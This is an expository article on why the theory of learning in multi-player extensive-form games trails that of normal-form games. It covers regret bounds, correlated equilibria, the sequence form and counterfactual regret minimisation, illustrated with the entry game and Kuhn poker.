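# Learning in extensive-form games with many players, and why its theory trails that of normal-form games

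## Game trees, strategies and learning by repeated play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The theory of learning in games studies what happens when the same players meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour in the light of past payoffs. Most of its results concern normal-form games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which all players choose once, at the same time, from a set of actions. In poker, players act in turn, chance deals the cards, and each player lacks some information that others have. Extensive-form games model poker, and most bargaining and business rivalry, as a tree of moves and chance events together with a description of what each player knows when moving.

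Learning algorithms for such trees have done well in practice, and the programs that beat human poker players between 2015 and 2019 relied on them, but the theory is patchier. Piliouras, Sim and colleagues wrote in *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (2022) that research had concentrated on normal-form games and that understanding of extensive-form games, particularly those with many agents, "lags far behind". According to *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022), results for trees "have often lagged behind" those for normal-form games. Researchers presenting an advance have a reason to stress how little came before, so these remarks are worth checking result by result.

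How far the theory of learning in extensive-form games trails that of normal-form games depends on what the players are asked to learn. Part of the gap has closed. Theorists had known for more than twenty years of simple rules that lead the players of a normal-form game to a correlated equilibrium, a kind of coordinated play. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli and Farina, 2020) gave the first such rules for the tree version of that equilibrium, with any number of players. Another part of the gap is permanent, because provably no efficient rule can achieve in a tree what some rule achieves in a normal-form game. On some other questions, nobody has found either a rule or a proof that none exists.

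### The entry game as a tree and as a table

A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and chooses between a price war, which gives each firm −1, and accommodation, which gives each firm 1. The open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) and lecture notes from the University of Helsinki use the same example with slightly different payoffs.

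The tree has two decision points and three endings, and each ending has a payoff for each player. Information sets represent what a player knows. Each one is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must make the same choice at all of them. In the entry game, every information set holds a single position. In Kuhn poker, a small game with two players, one round of betting and a deck of King, Queen and Jack, a player with the Queen does not know whether the opponent has the King or the Jack, so those two positions form one information set.

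A plan, or pure strategy, names one action at every information set of a player, including those that may never come up. The entrant's plans are "stay out" and "enter". The incumbent's are "fight if there is entry" and "accommodate if there is entry". Setting plans against each other turns the tree into a table, with the entrant's payoff first:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
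| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two cells in the top row are identical because the incumbent's plan makes no difference when the entrant stays away. The table omits the order of moves, so it also fits a different game in which the incumbent has to commit to a policy without seeing the entrant's move.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The table has two in pure strategies. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent already gets 2, so neither gains by deviating. The textbook calls this second equilibrium an incredible threat, since an incumbent that actually faced entry would lose by fighting. It is still a Nash equilibrium because the decision to fight lies off-path,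 in a part of the tree that current play reaches with probability zero, so a bad plan there doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff. The same is true during learning, which is why repeated play can leave such a threat in place. Manea's *Extensive Form Games* gives a cruder example, in which a player threatens to blow up both parties with a grenade unless the other hands over $1,000. That game has three pure Nash equilibria, but players act in their own interest at every decision point in only one of them.

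The entry game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero at every ending, but here they add up to 2, −2 and 2. Both firms can lose at once, and both would rather avoid that.

### Randomising in a tree

Players in a tree can also randomise, in two ways. With a mixed strategy, a player draws a whole plan from a probability distribution before the game and follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player has a separate distribution over actions at each information set and draws an action on arriving there. The two are equivalent in the entry game, because each firm has only one information set, but the distinction matters when a player moves more than once.

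In Manea's example, a player chooses A or B and later, after the opponent moves, chooses C or D without remembering the first choice. If the player picks the plan "A then C" or "B then D" with probability one half each, only those two combinations occur. No behaviour strategy can produce this distribution, because it randomises separately at each decision and the second choice cannot depend on the forgotten first one. Tossing a fair coin at each decision, for example, gives each of the four combinations probability one quarter.

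Perfect recall, the standard assumption that no player ever forgets what they once knew or did, removes the difficulty. In the tree, it means that the same sequence of the player's own actions leads to every position in an information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall the two ways of randomising are equivalent, meaning that for each mixed strategy some behaviour strategy gives every ending the same probability, and conversely. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) constructs the behaviour strategy by dividing the probability that the mixed strategy plays the player's own sequence up to and including an action by the probability that it plays the sequence just before it. The result is how often the player should take that action. Since Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, perfect recall guarantees one in behaviour strategies too.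 Without perfect recall, according to *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023), many natural problems about trees become NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Every tree can be turned into a table, so learning rules for normal-form games carry over with all their guarantees, but the table quickly becomes too large to use. A player with n information sets and two actions at each has 2ⁿ plans. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets and therefore 64 plans, so a tree with 30 endings becomes a table with 4,096 cells. With twenty information sets, which is very few for a card game, a player has more than a million plans. In a large game, a player who tracked each plan separately could not finish even the first round. Much of the work on trees therefore aims to get the same guarantees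 without writing out the table, often by using a more compact description of strategies called the sequence form.

Any normal-form game can be turned into a tree without growing exponentially, by having the players move one after another without seeing the earlier moves. Impossibility results for normal-form games therefore also hold for trees. Positive results carry over to trees only with an exponential blowup, unless someone finds a way to avoid it.

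### Repeated play and regret

In the usual model of learning, every player picks a strategy in each round, receives a payoff signal, and uses it to choose a strategy for the next round. With the most informative signal, the player learns how each of their strategies would have done against the strategies the others just played. Learning is harder for a player who sees only the moves that were made, such as a poker player whose opponent folds without showing their cards, because that player has much less information.

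Learning is uncoupled when each player updates their strategy using their own payoffs, without knowing the payoffs of others. For example, two firms can learn this way if each knows its own accounts but not the other's. In self-play, a programmer assigns a copy of a learning algorithm to every player and has the copies play one another. This is the usual way to compute strategies for large games.

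To judge how well a player has learned, theorists mostly use external regret: how much more the player would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Write xᵢ(t) for the strategy of player i in round t, x₋ᵢ(t) for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. After T rounds the regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max over x̂ of Σₜ [ uᵢ(x̂, x₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(xᵢ(t), x₋ᵢ(t)) ],

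where t runs from 1 to T and x̂ over all strategies of player i. Suppose the entrant enters ten times, and the incumbent fights six times and accommodates four times. The entrant has earned −2. Staying out throughout would have earned 0, and entering throughout is what it did, so its regret is 2. The comparison holds the incumbent's record fixed, though an incumbent that met no entrants might have changed its policy. Regret measures how well a player answered what the others in fact did, which is less than how well the player could have done.

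A player has vanishing regret if Rᵢ(T)/T tends to zero, whatever the others do. Deterministic algorithms fail this standard. In an example from Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), an adversary who can predict the algorithm's action each round gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The algorithm's total payoff is 0, while at least one fixed action would have received a payoff of 1 in at least half the rounds. Randomised algorithms can avoid this problem. The exponential weights rule, for instance, plays every action with some probability and increases an action's weight exponentially with its total past payoff. Its regret vanishes against any opponents.

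External regret is the weakest member of a family. *Learning in games* (Farina, 2023) starts from a set Φ of rules, each of which replaces the strategy a player used with another, and defines Φ-regret as the gain from applying the best of these rules to the whole history. If Φ contains only rules of the form "always play x̂ instead", the result is external regret. If Φ contains every rule, including ones such as "wherever I entered, I should have stayed out, and wherever I stayed out, I should have entered", the result is swap regret. One permanent difference between normal-form and extensive-form games concerns swap regret. Hartline reports that in normal-form games, vanishing swap regret also protects a learner from an opponent who tries to steer the learning process for profit, while in extensive-form games this protection requires a stronger guarantee.

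### Average play and current play

Matching pennies is the standard test of what it means for learning to settle down. Two players, Ann and Bob, each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they do not. The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, as Mohri notes in his *Advanced Machine Learning* lecture slides. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

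Suppose both players start with heads, and each then plays the best response to the other's last move. Bob switches to tails, Ann follows him to tails, Bob switches back to heads, Ann follows again, and the cycle restarts. Over these four rounds, each player shows heads half the time, and neither could have done better with a fixed choice. Their average play has reached the equilibrium, but neither player uses the equilibrium strategy in any round or gets closer to it over time.

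Time-average convergence means that the average of past play approaches equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence means that the strategies currently in use do. Responding to the opponent's last move is a poor rule, because an opponent who recognized it could win every time, but better rules also show this difference between average and current play. According to Markakis, in *On Multiplicative Weights Update and Mirror-Prox Methods for Zero-Sum Games*, the standard versions of gradient descent and multiplicative weights converge only on average. This is a nuisance when computing a poker strategy through self-play, since the program has to store the average strategy and play that. It may be a more serious problem when predicting what firms will do next month, because an equilibrium reached only on average may not describe their play in any given month.

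### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

With more than two players, learning naturally leads to a form of coordinated play. It can be described using an imaginary mediator, who draws a combination of strategies from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player their part, but cannot enforce it. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, uses the example of a traffic light where two drivers meet at a junction. If one goes and the other stops, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. If both stop, each earns 0, and if both go, each earns −5. The light shows "go" to one driver and "stop" to the other, with even odds.

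The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player gains by deciding, before hearing the recommendation, to ignore the mediator. A driver who obeys the light earns 0.5 on average. Always stopping earns 0, and always going earns half of 1 plus half of −5, which is −2, so the light is a CCE. (Barakat's notes give 0.5 for always going, but this slip doesn't change the conclusion.) In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deviating even after hearing the recommendation. The light is also a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who sees "go" knows the other sees "stop", and vice versa, so neither gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, but neither converse holds.

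A short proof shows that if all players have vanishing external regret, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Average joint play is the distribution that results when a mediator picks one of the T past rounds uniformly at random and tells everyone to play as they did in that round.

1. A player i who obeys earns (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(xᵢ(t), x₋ᵢ(t)), the average of what i really earned.
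2. A player i who ignores the mediator and always plays x̂, while the others obey, earns (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(x̂, x₋ᵢ(t)).
3. By the definition of regret, the second amount exceeds the first by at most Rᵢ(T)/T, which tends to zero.

The argument holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict. It also holds for trees, with x̂ ranging over plans. The mediator then recommends whole plans, and each player decides whether to follow the recommendation before seeing it. Researchers call this the normal-form CCE of the tree, to distinguish it from versions in which the mediator gives advice move by move.

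### What a third player changes

Two players with opposed interests get something better than a CCE. Let u(x, y) be what the first player wins and the second loses, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies. Farina adds up the two regrets. The players' actual earnings cancel, because one's gain is the other's loss, and what remains, divided by T, is

max over x̂ of u(x̂, ȳ) − min over ŷ of u(x̄, ŷ).

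This is exactly the total that the two players could still gain by deviating from their average strategies. It shrinks to zero along with the regrets, so the pair of averages approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a tree, the averages have to be taken over plans. Averaging the behaviour at each information set separately does not work, because it ignores how often play got there.

The traffic light game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions, pays the drivers whatever they win and collects whatever they lose. If the drivers take turns going, each earns 0.5 a round on average, compared with 0 for always stopping and −2 for always going, so neither driver has any regret, and neither does the third player. Each driver goes half the time, but if they did so independently, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and earn −1 each on average. Either would then do better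 by always stopping, so their average strategies are far from a Nash equilibrium.

An easily overlooked step in Farina's proof fails. It replaces the average payoff against a series of opponents' strategies with the payoff against their average. The two are equal with one opponent, but the third player faces two at once. That player loses 1 in every round when the drivers take turns, but would gain 2 a round if they randomised independently at the same frequencies, because averaging each player's strategy separately removes the coordination between them. The step still holds with more players if each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player contests, since every term then involves a single opponent. Piliouras and colleagues study network games of this kind.

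A better learning rule is unlikely to fix this for games in general. Barakat's notes trace the reason to work from 2006 and 2009 showing that computing a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The result covers two-player games that are not zero-sum as well as games with three or more players, so the difficulty does not require many players. If simple learning rules led quickly to Nash equilibrium in all games, running them would be a polynomial-time method. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, concludes that hardness precludes convergence of play itself beyond two-player zero-sum games. That is right for games in general, but there are exceptions among special classes. Piliouras and colleagues proved that in their network games the strategies in current use converge to a Nash equilibrium, with any number of players.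 The general hardness applies equally to normal-form and extensive-form games, so it does not explain why the theory of extensive-form games trails.

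## What has been proved for normal-form games

Even with unlimited computing power, players would have trouble learning a Nash equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled learning cannot always reach one. Their theorem covers rules in which each player's next step depends only on the current strategies and that player's own payoffs. Such a player must react to given strategies in the same way in every game where their own payoffs are the same. Hart and Mas-Colell found a family of small three-player games, each with a single Nash equilibrium, in which no single set of reactions leads to the equilibrium in every game.

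Jason Milionis and co-authors, in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), drop the requirement that learning be uncoupled. They prove that some games still have no dynamics in which Nash equilibria are the only states that play can keep returning to, even with the help of tiny nudges. Their proof uses a game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. If all play ended up on that loop, the loop would have to match the whole space of strategies in certain topological respects. It can't, because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies does not.

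Both results, like all impossibility results for normal-form games, also hold for extensive-form games. The comparison between the two theories therefore concerns what is still possible, namely how fast players reach coarse correlated and correlated equilibria, and in which special games play itself settles at a Nash equilibrium.

### Hedge and its optimistic version

Hedge is the usual name in this literature for the exponential weights rule. Let Uₐ(t) be the total payoff that action a would have earned over the first t rounds against what the other players did. In round t + 1, Hedge plays a with probability proportional to

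exp(η · Uₐ(t)),

where the learning rate η sets how strongly the player responds to past payoffs. Optimistic Hedge counts the latest round twice. If uₐ(t) is what a would have earned in round t, the probability is proportional to

exp(η · (Uₐ(t) + uₐ(t))).

The extra term acts as a forecast that each action's payoff in the next round will be the same as in the last one. Suppose that η is 0.5 and that the total payoff so far would have been 5 for always playing heads and 4 for always playing tails, including 1 for heads and 0 for tails in the latest round. Hedge then plays heads with probability 62%, and Optimistic Hedge with probability 73%.

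Using the last round's payoffs to forecast the next round's does not help against arbitrary opponents, because an adversary can make each round unlike the last. No rule can then guarantee regret below the order of √(T log d) over T rounds, where d is the number of actions. In self-play, however, an action's expected payoff in a fixed game changes only when the opponents change their strategies, as *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) explains. If all players change their strategies gradually, the last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's.

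An inequality that most of this work shares makes the argument precise. In the form that Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, use, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and η at most 1/8, a player's regret is at most

(log d)/η + (2η/3) · D − (η/3) · V.

D sums, over all rounds, the variance of the change in payoffs since the previous round, so it measures the forecast errors. V sums the variance of the payoffs themselves. Both variances are taken across actions, weighted by the player's probabilities of choosing them. If D is at most half of V plus some constant B, the last two terms cancel except for a remainder of (2/3)ηB. So to prove low regret in self-play, it is enough to show that payoffs change slowly compared with how much they differ between actions.

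### From T^(1/4) to a bound that does not grow

Vasilis Syrgkanis and co-authors introduced this kind of inequality in 2015. With learning rate η, a strategy moves by about η per round, so the squared forecast errors over T rounds add up to about η²T. Ignoring dependence on the size of the game, regret is then at most about 1/η + η³T. The best choice of η is T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(1/4), compared with √T for plain Hedge.

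The same inequality shows that the sum of the players' regrets stays below a constant. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* that one player's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret in this sum. The distance from a CCE depends on the player with the most regret, so a bound on the sum does not by itself bound that distance.

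Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, lowered the regret bound for Optimistic Hedge with n players to the order of n · log d · log⁴T. They analyzed changes in the payoffs, changes in those changes, and so on for up to about log T levels. In self-play with a small learning rate, the higher levels become tiny, which limits how erratic the first level can be. Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, sharpened this argument and reached √n · log d · log T with the same algorithm. Others had already reached log T in 2022, but with a modified algorithm. Dagan and colleagues then gave a shorter proof of Ha's bound with explicit constants, for a learning rate of 1/(8704 √n log T).

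In 2026 several groups removed the dependence on T altogether. Liu and colleagues used an algorithm called ECHO-OFTRL, and Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, used one called HOOD. The two groups independently arrived at similar methods. Both add an artificial option that always scores zero to the options against which the player is measured. Regret measured this way is never negative, so no player's good results can offset another's bad ones.

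Both algorithms also use better forecasts, and the proof for HOOD shows why the number of players matters. When Ann's payoffs change, some other player's strategy must have changed, which in turn reflects an earlier change in that player's payoffs, and so on. At each step back, either the proof controls the change directly or the chain reaches a player not yet in it. With n players, no new players remain after n steps. HOOD therefore forecasts from the last n + 1 rounds, so that its forecast error is a change of order n + 1. A plain forecast of this kind could magnify oscillations by a factor of 2^(n+1), so HOOD gives older rounds less weight.

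The resulting bounds are of order n²¹ · log⁴d for ECHO-OFTRL and n³ · log²d for HOOD. Soleymani and Piliouras improved the bound to √n · log d with a forecast based only on the last round. Their algorithm, MORM, builds on regret matching, which favours each action according to how much more it would have earned than the strategy the player used. MORM multiplies each action's weight by a factor based on the latest payoff, whereas earlier methods added the forecast to the running total.

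### Whether plain Optimistic Hedge is enough

These algorithms are more elaborate than Optimistic Hedge, and it was unclear whether they needed to be. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that Optimistic Hedge with a small enough fixed learning rate also has regret that does not grow with T. The proof shows that a finite bound exists for each number of players and actions, but not how large it is.

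Dagan and colleagues found that in two-player games, a learning rate proportional to 1/d keeps each player's regret at most on the order of d · log d, however long they play. But they also found that with n ≥ 3 players, for any fixed learning rate up to some constant, there is a game in which some player's regret eventually exceeds an exponential function of n · d.

With two players, a feedback loop stabilizes learning. Bob's payoffs change only when Ann changes her strategy, and she does so only when her own actions differ in payoff. V measures those differences, so they offset the forecast errors. A third player breaks the loop, because a contest between the other two can make Ann's payoffs swing.

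The lower bound relies on a case in which forecasting increases regret. If payoffs oscillate slightly with frequency ω, regret changes at a rate proportional to ½ − cos ω. This rate is negative for cycles longer than six rounds, so the forecast helps, but for shorter cycles regret grows in every round. Dagan and colleagues built games in which two players fall into a four-round cycle and a third watches them. Since a small learning rate produces only slow oscillations, they linked groups of eight actions in a chain, with each group oscillating twice as fast as the one before. With enough actions, the chain reaches the four-round cycle even if the first group oscillates very slowly. A player could avoid this by choosing an exponentially small learning rate, but would then learn so slowly that the regret would be exponentially large anyway.

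None of this contradicts the logarithmic bound, which uses a learning rate matched to the number of rounds. The problem arises only when one fixed rate is used for an unlimited number of rounds.

Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, solved the problem by letting the learning rate vary. Their algorithm, CAOH, lowers a player's learning rate when that player is doing much better than any fixed action would have, which keeps the other players' payoffs predictable. The rate is 1/√(β² + (R/Λ)²), with β = 128√n and Λ = 16(1 + log d), where R is a softened form of regret. The softening is needed because Hedge always leaves some probability on bad actions. With ordinary regret, the resulting losses would lower the learning rate and keep the player on those actions for longer, and Ha and Luo proved that regret can then grow in proportion to T. With the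 softened form, regret never exceeds 5120 √n log d, which is of the same order as MORM's bound. CAOH also has an efficient version for game trees, while nobody has yet shown that MORM does.

### What the constants mean in rounds

A constant regret bound is eventually smaller than one that grows with √T, but how many rounds that takes depends on the constant. HOOD, MORM and CAOH have bounds with explicit constants. The bound of Liu and colleagues has an unspecified constant in front of (n + 1)²¹, which is already more than four trillion for three players, though they say they made no attempt to reduce the exponent.

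In a game with three players, ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, MORM's regret bound of 96 √n (2 + log d) is about 715 for every T. The average joint play after T rounds is therefore a CCE up to an error of 715/T, so no player could gain more than this per round by ignoring the mediator. This guarantees an error of 0.01 after about 72,000 rounds. Plain Hedge, with a learning rate tuned to the number of rounds, has regret of at most √(T · log d / 2), which guarantees the same error after only about 12,000. The table gives the number of rounds after which each bound guarantees a given error. HOOD's bound assumes payoffs between −1 and 1, so its figures are adjusted for the narrower range.

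| Rule | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 | Error 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 12,000 | 1.2 million | 115 million |
| MORM (Soleymani and Piliouras) | 72,000 | 720,000 | 7.2 million |
| CAOH (Ha and Luo) | 2.0 million | 20 million | 204 million |
| HOOD (Abbadi and colleagues) | 4.4 million | 44 million | 439 million |

MORM's guarantee becomes better than Hedge's only after about 445,000 rounds, and the guarantees of CAOH and HOOD do so only after hundreds of millions of rounds or more. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual play may settle much sooner. For now, though, the constant bounds matter more for theory than for choosing an algorithm for a game of this size.

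The bounds also require every player to use the same algorithm and to learn, after each round, exactly what each action would have earned on average against the others' strategies. According to Abbadi and colleagues, constant regret is impossible without such complete feedback, except in very special cases. If the other players behave arbitrarily, CAOH and a version of MORM still have regret of order √(T log d).

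Optimistic Hedge has been known since 2013 to have constant regret in two-player zero-sum games, of order log d when both players have d actions. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that this order is the best possible.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

A player can have no external regret and still be making an obvious mistake. Suppose a commuter cycles on five dry days and takes the bus on five wet ones, earning 1 each day. On dry days, the bus would have earned 0 and walking 2. On wet days, cycling would have earned 0 and walking −1. The commuter earned 10 in total, and any single choice for all ten days would have earned 5, so the external regret is −5. But walking whenever the commuter cycled would have raised the total to 15, so the swap regret is 5.

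Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action.

1. In each round, the copy for action a proposes a probability distribution qₐ over all the actions, to be used in place of a.
2. The player chooses a distribution x that these proposals leave unchanged. If the player drew an action a from x and then replaced it with a draw from qₐ, the result would again have distribution x. Mathematicians call x a stationary distribution, and one always exists.
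3. After the round, the player passes the payoffs of all the actions to each copy, multiplied for copy a by xₐ, the probability of playing a.

By step 2, the player's payoff equals the sum of what the copies earned. A rule φ replaces each action a with some action φ(a). For any such rule, copy a would have gained at most its own external regret by always proposing φ(a), so the player would have gained at most the sum of the copies' regrets by following φ. This sum therefore bounds the swap regret.

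The argument for correlated equilibrium is the same as the earlier one from external regret to CCE, except that the player now hears the recommendation before replacing it according to φ. The player gains at most the swap regret divided by T, which tends to zero if swap regret grows more slowly than T.

Bounds on swap regret have improved similarly. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) attributes a bound of order n · d^(5/2) · log T to a 2022 paper and obtains a similar one for players who do not know in advance how large the payoffs can be. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) reports that later work in 2026 reached a bound that does not grow with T.

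The bounds for swap regret grow polynomially with the number of actions, while the best bounds for external regret grow only logarithmically. The difference is tolerable in a normal-form game with ten actions, but in a tree, a player with two actions at each of twenty information sets has more than a million plans. The logarithm of that number is about 14, while its 5/2 power is more than 10¹⁵, and the Blum–Mansour method would need a copy of an external-regret algorithm for each plan. The right definition of swap regret for trees is also unsettled. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates.

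### Games in which play itself settles

The results so far concern averages over past rounds. For the strategies players use in the current round, the best-understood case is again the two-player zero-sum game, where plain Hedge can spiral away from the equilibrium. According to *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), a 2019 paper proved that Optimistic Hedge converges if the equilibrium is unique, and a 2021 paper proved that it does so at a linear rate, meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically. The factor by which it shrinks depends on the game, so convergence can still be slow.

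Lazarsfeld and colleagues extended the linear rate to harmonic games, which can have any number of players. A game is harmonic if one can give each action of each player a positive weight such that, at every combination of actions, the weighted sum of what all the players would gain or lose by switching to each of their other actions is zero. Matching pennies is an example, with all weights equal. When both coins show heads, Ann would lose 2 by switching and Bob would gain 2, and the other three combinations balance in the same way. The entry game is not harmonic. If the entrant has entered and the incumbent fights, the entrant would gain 1 by staying out and the incumbent would gain 2 by accommodating, and no positive weights can make two gains sum to zero.

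Harmonic games need not be zero-sum and can have many Nash equilibria. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that if all players use Optimistic Hedge, or one of several related optimistic rules, with a small fixed learning rate, their strategies converge at a linear rate to a Nash equilibrium that depends on where they start. The proof also assumes a mild condition on the game. Without the forecast that makes these rules optimistic, the strategies move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, at least in harmonic games made up of two-player contests.

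The theorem does not contradict the impossibility results because it applies only to harmonic games, and most games with three or more players are not harmonic. In a harmonic game, the balance has to hold at every combination of actions, with only one weight per action to adjust.

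## Writing strategies compactly and learning at each decision point

The learning rules for normal-form games keep a separate weight for every action, which in a game tree means one for every plan. Kuhn poker shows how many weights that takes and how few should be enough. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive a card. The first player checks or bets another chip. The second player can fold or call after a bet, and check or bet after a check. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. The higher card wins unless someone folds.

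Some of the first player's 64 plans are duplicates, because a player who bets with the Queen never has to answer a bet with the Queen. Merging the duplicates leaves three plans for each card (bet, check and then fold, or check and then call), or 3³ = 27 in total, but this number still grows exponentially with the number of cards. With 52 different cards, the first player would have about 6 × 10²⁴ merged plans but only four possible actions for each card, or 208 in total, so a practical learning method has to work with something like the 208 actions.

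### The sequence form

Behaviour strategies are compact, but payoffs are not linear in them. *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) describes a Kuhn poker strategy in which the first player checks with a certain card 10% of the time and then folds to a bet 80% of the time. If the second player bets 40% of the time after a check, the probability that a given deal occurs and ends in this fold is 1/6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8. The first player chooses both 0.1 and 0.8, so the payoff contains a product of that player's own variables.

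Averaging strategies separately at each information set can change how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the first player checks the King and calls in one round. In the next round the player bets the King, but would have folded it to a bet after checking. The averaged strategy checks the King half the time and then folds to half of all bets. Against an opponent who always bets after a check, the player folds in a quarter of the deals in which they hold the King, although neither original strategy ever led to that fold.

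The sequence form solves the problem by storing the products themselves. For each of a player's actions, it records the probability that the player contributes to getting there and taking it, ignoring chance and everyone else. I. V. Romanovskii described it in 1962, and several others found it independently decades later. Write ja for action a at information set j, and p(j) for the player's last action before j, or ∅ if there was none. Perfect recall ensures that p(j) is unique. A sequence-form strategy is a list x of non-negative numbers with

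x[∅] = 1 and x[p(j)] = Σₐ x[ja] for every information set j.

The second condition means that the probability flowing into an information set equals the probability flowing out of it. If we take the three cards to be the Jack, Queen and King, in that order, Farina's strategy converts as follows.

| Card | Checks | Then folds to a bet | x[check] | x[bet] | x[check, fold] | x[check, call] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
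| Jack | 10% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Queen | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| King | 75% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.675 |

Division recovers the probabilities at each decision point. For example, the player with the Queen folds to a bet with probability 0.2/0.5 = 40%. *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (2019) describes the conversion in the other direction as scaling, where each local distribution is multiplied by the probability of the action that leads to it.

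The expected payoff of a player is now a sum over the endings z of the tree:

The expected payoff in a two-player game is Σ_z (payoff at z) × (probability of the chance moves) × x[last action of player 1 before z] × y[last action of player 2 before z], where z ranges over the ways the game can end.

The probability of each ending includes a single number from each player's vector, so the expected payoff is linear in a player's own vector when the others' vectors are fixed. The fold with the Jack, for example, now has probability 1/6 × 0.08 × 0.4. The payoffs of Kuhn poker fit in a matrix with 30 non-zero entries, one for each ending, while the table of plans had 4,096 cells. In the King example, averaging the two sequence-form vectors gives 0.5 for checking, 0.5 for betting, 0 for checking and folding, and 0.5 for checking and calling. The averaged player always calls after checking, as the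 original player did.

In two-player zero-sum games, the sequence form also makes finding a Nash equilibrium a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the game tree. With a third player, the expected payoff contains a product of three vectors, but it is still linear in each player's own vector, and the definition of regret requires only that linearity.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

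A sequence-form strategy has to satisfy many constraints at once, while Hedge and regret matching choose from a plain list of actions. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to use such a rule separately at every information set. The method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), became the basis of most poker programs.

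The idea is to give each information set its own regret. Let qₜ(j) be the probability that chance and the other players' strategies in round t lead to j, on the assumption that the player does everything possible to get there. Let Vₜ(j, a) be the player's expected payoff from j onwards after taking action a there and following the current strategy from then on, and Vₜ(j) the payoff from following the current strategy at j as well. The counterfactual regret for a in round t is

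rₜ(j, a) = qₜ(j) · [Vₜ(j, a) − Vₜ(j)],

and R(j, a) is the sum over all rounds so far. The weight qₜ(j) leaves out the player's own probability of reaching j. A player who never checks the Queen therefore still learns how to respond to a bet after checking it.

The main theorem is that a player's external regret in the whole tree is at most the sum, over information sets j, of the largest R(j, a), counting negative values as zero. The proof compares the current strategy with any fixed plan x̂, one decision at a time.

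1. Let the player follow x̂ at their first decision and the current strategy afterwards, then x̂ at the first two decisions, and so on until x̂ has replaced the current strategy altogether.
2. Each replacement changes the payoff only at information sets that x̂ itself allows the player to reach. At such a set j, the change is rₜ(j, x̂(j)), where x̂(j) is the action that x̂ prescribes there.
3. The total gain from playing x̂ in round t is therefore the sum of rₜ(j, x̂(j)) over the information sets that x̂ allows.
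4. Since x̂ stays the same in every round, so does this collection of information sets. Adding up the rounds gives a sum of terms R(j, x̂(j)), and each is at most the largest R(j, a) or zero, whichever is greater.

*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) gives a proof along these lines and traces it to the original CFR paper, where it is implicit.

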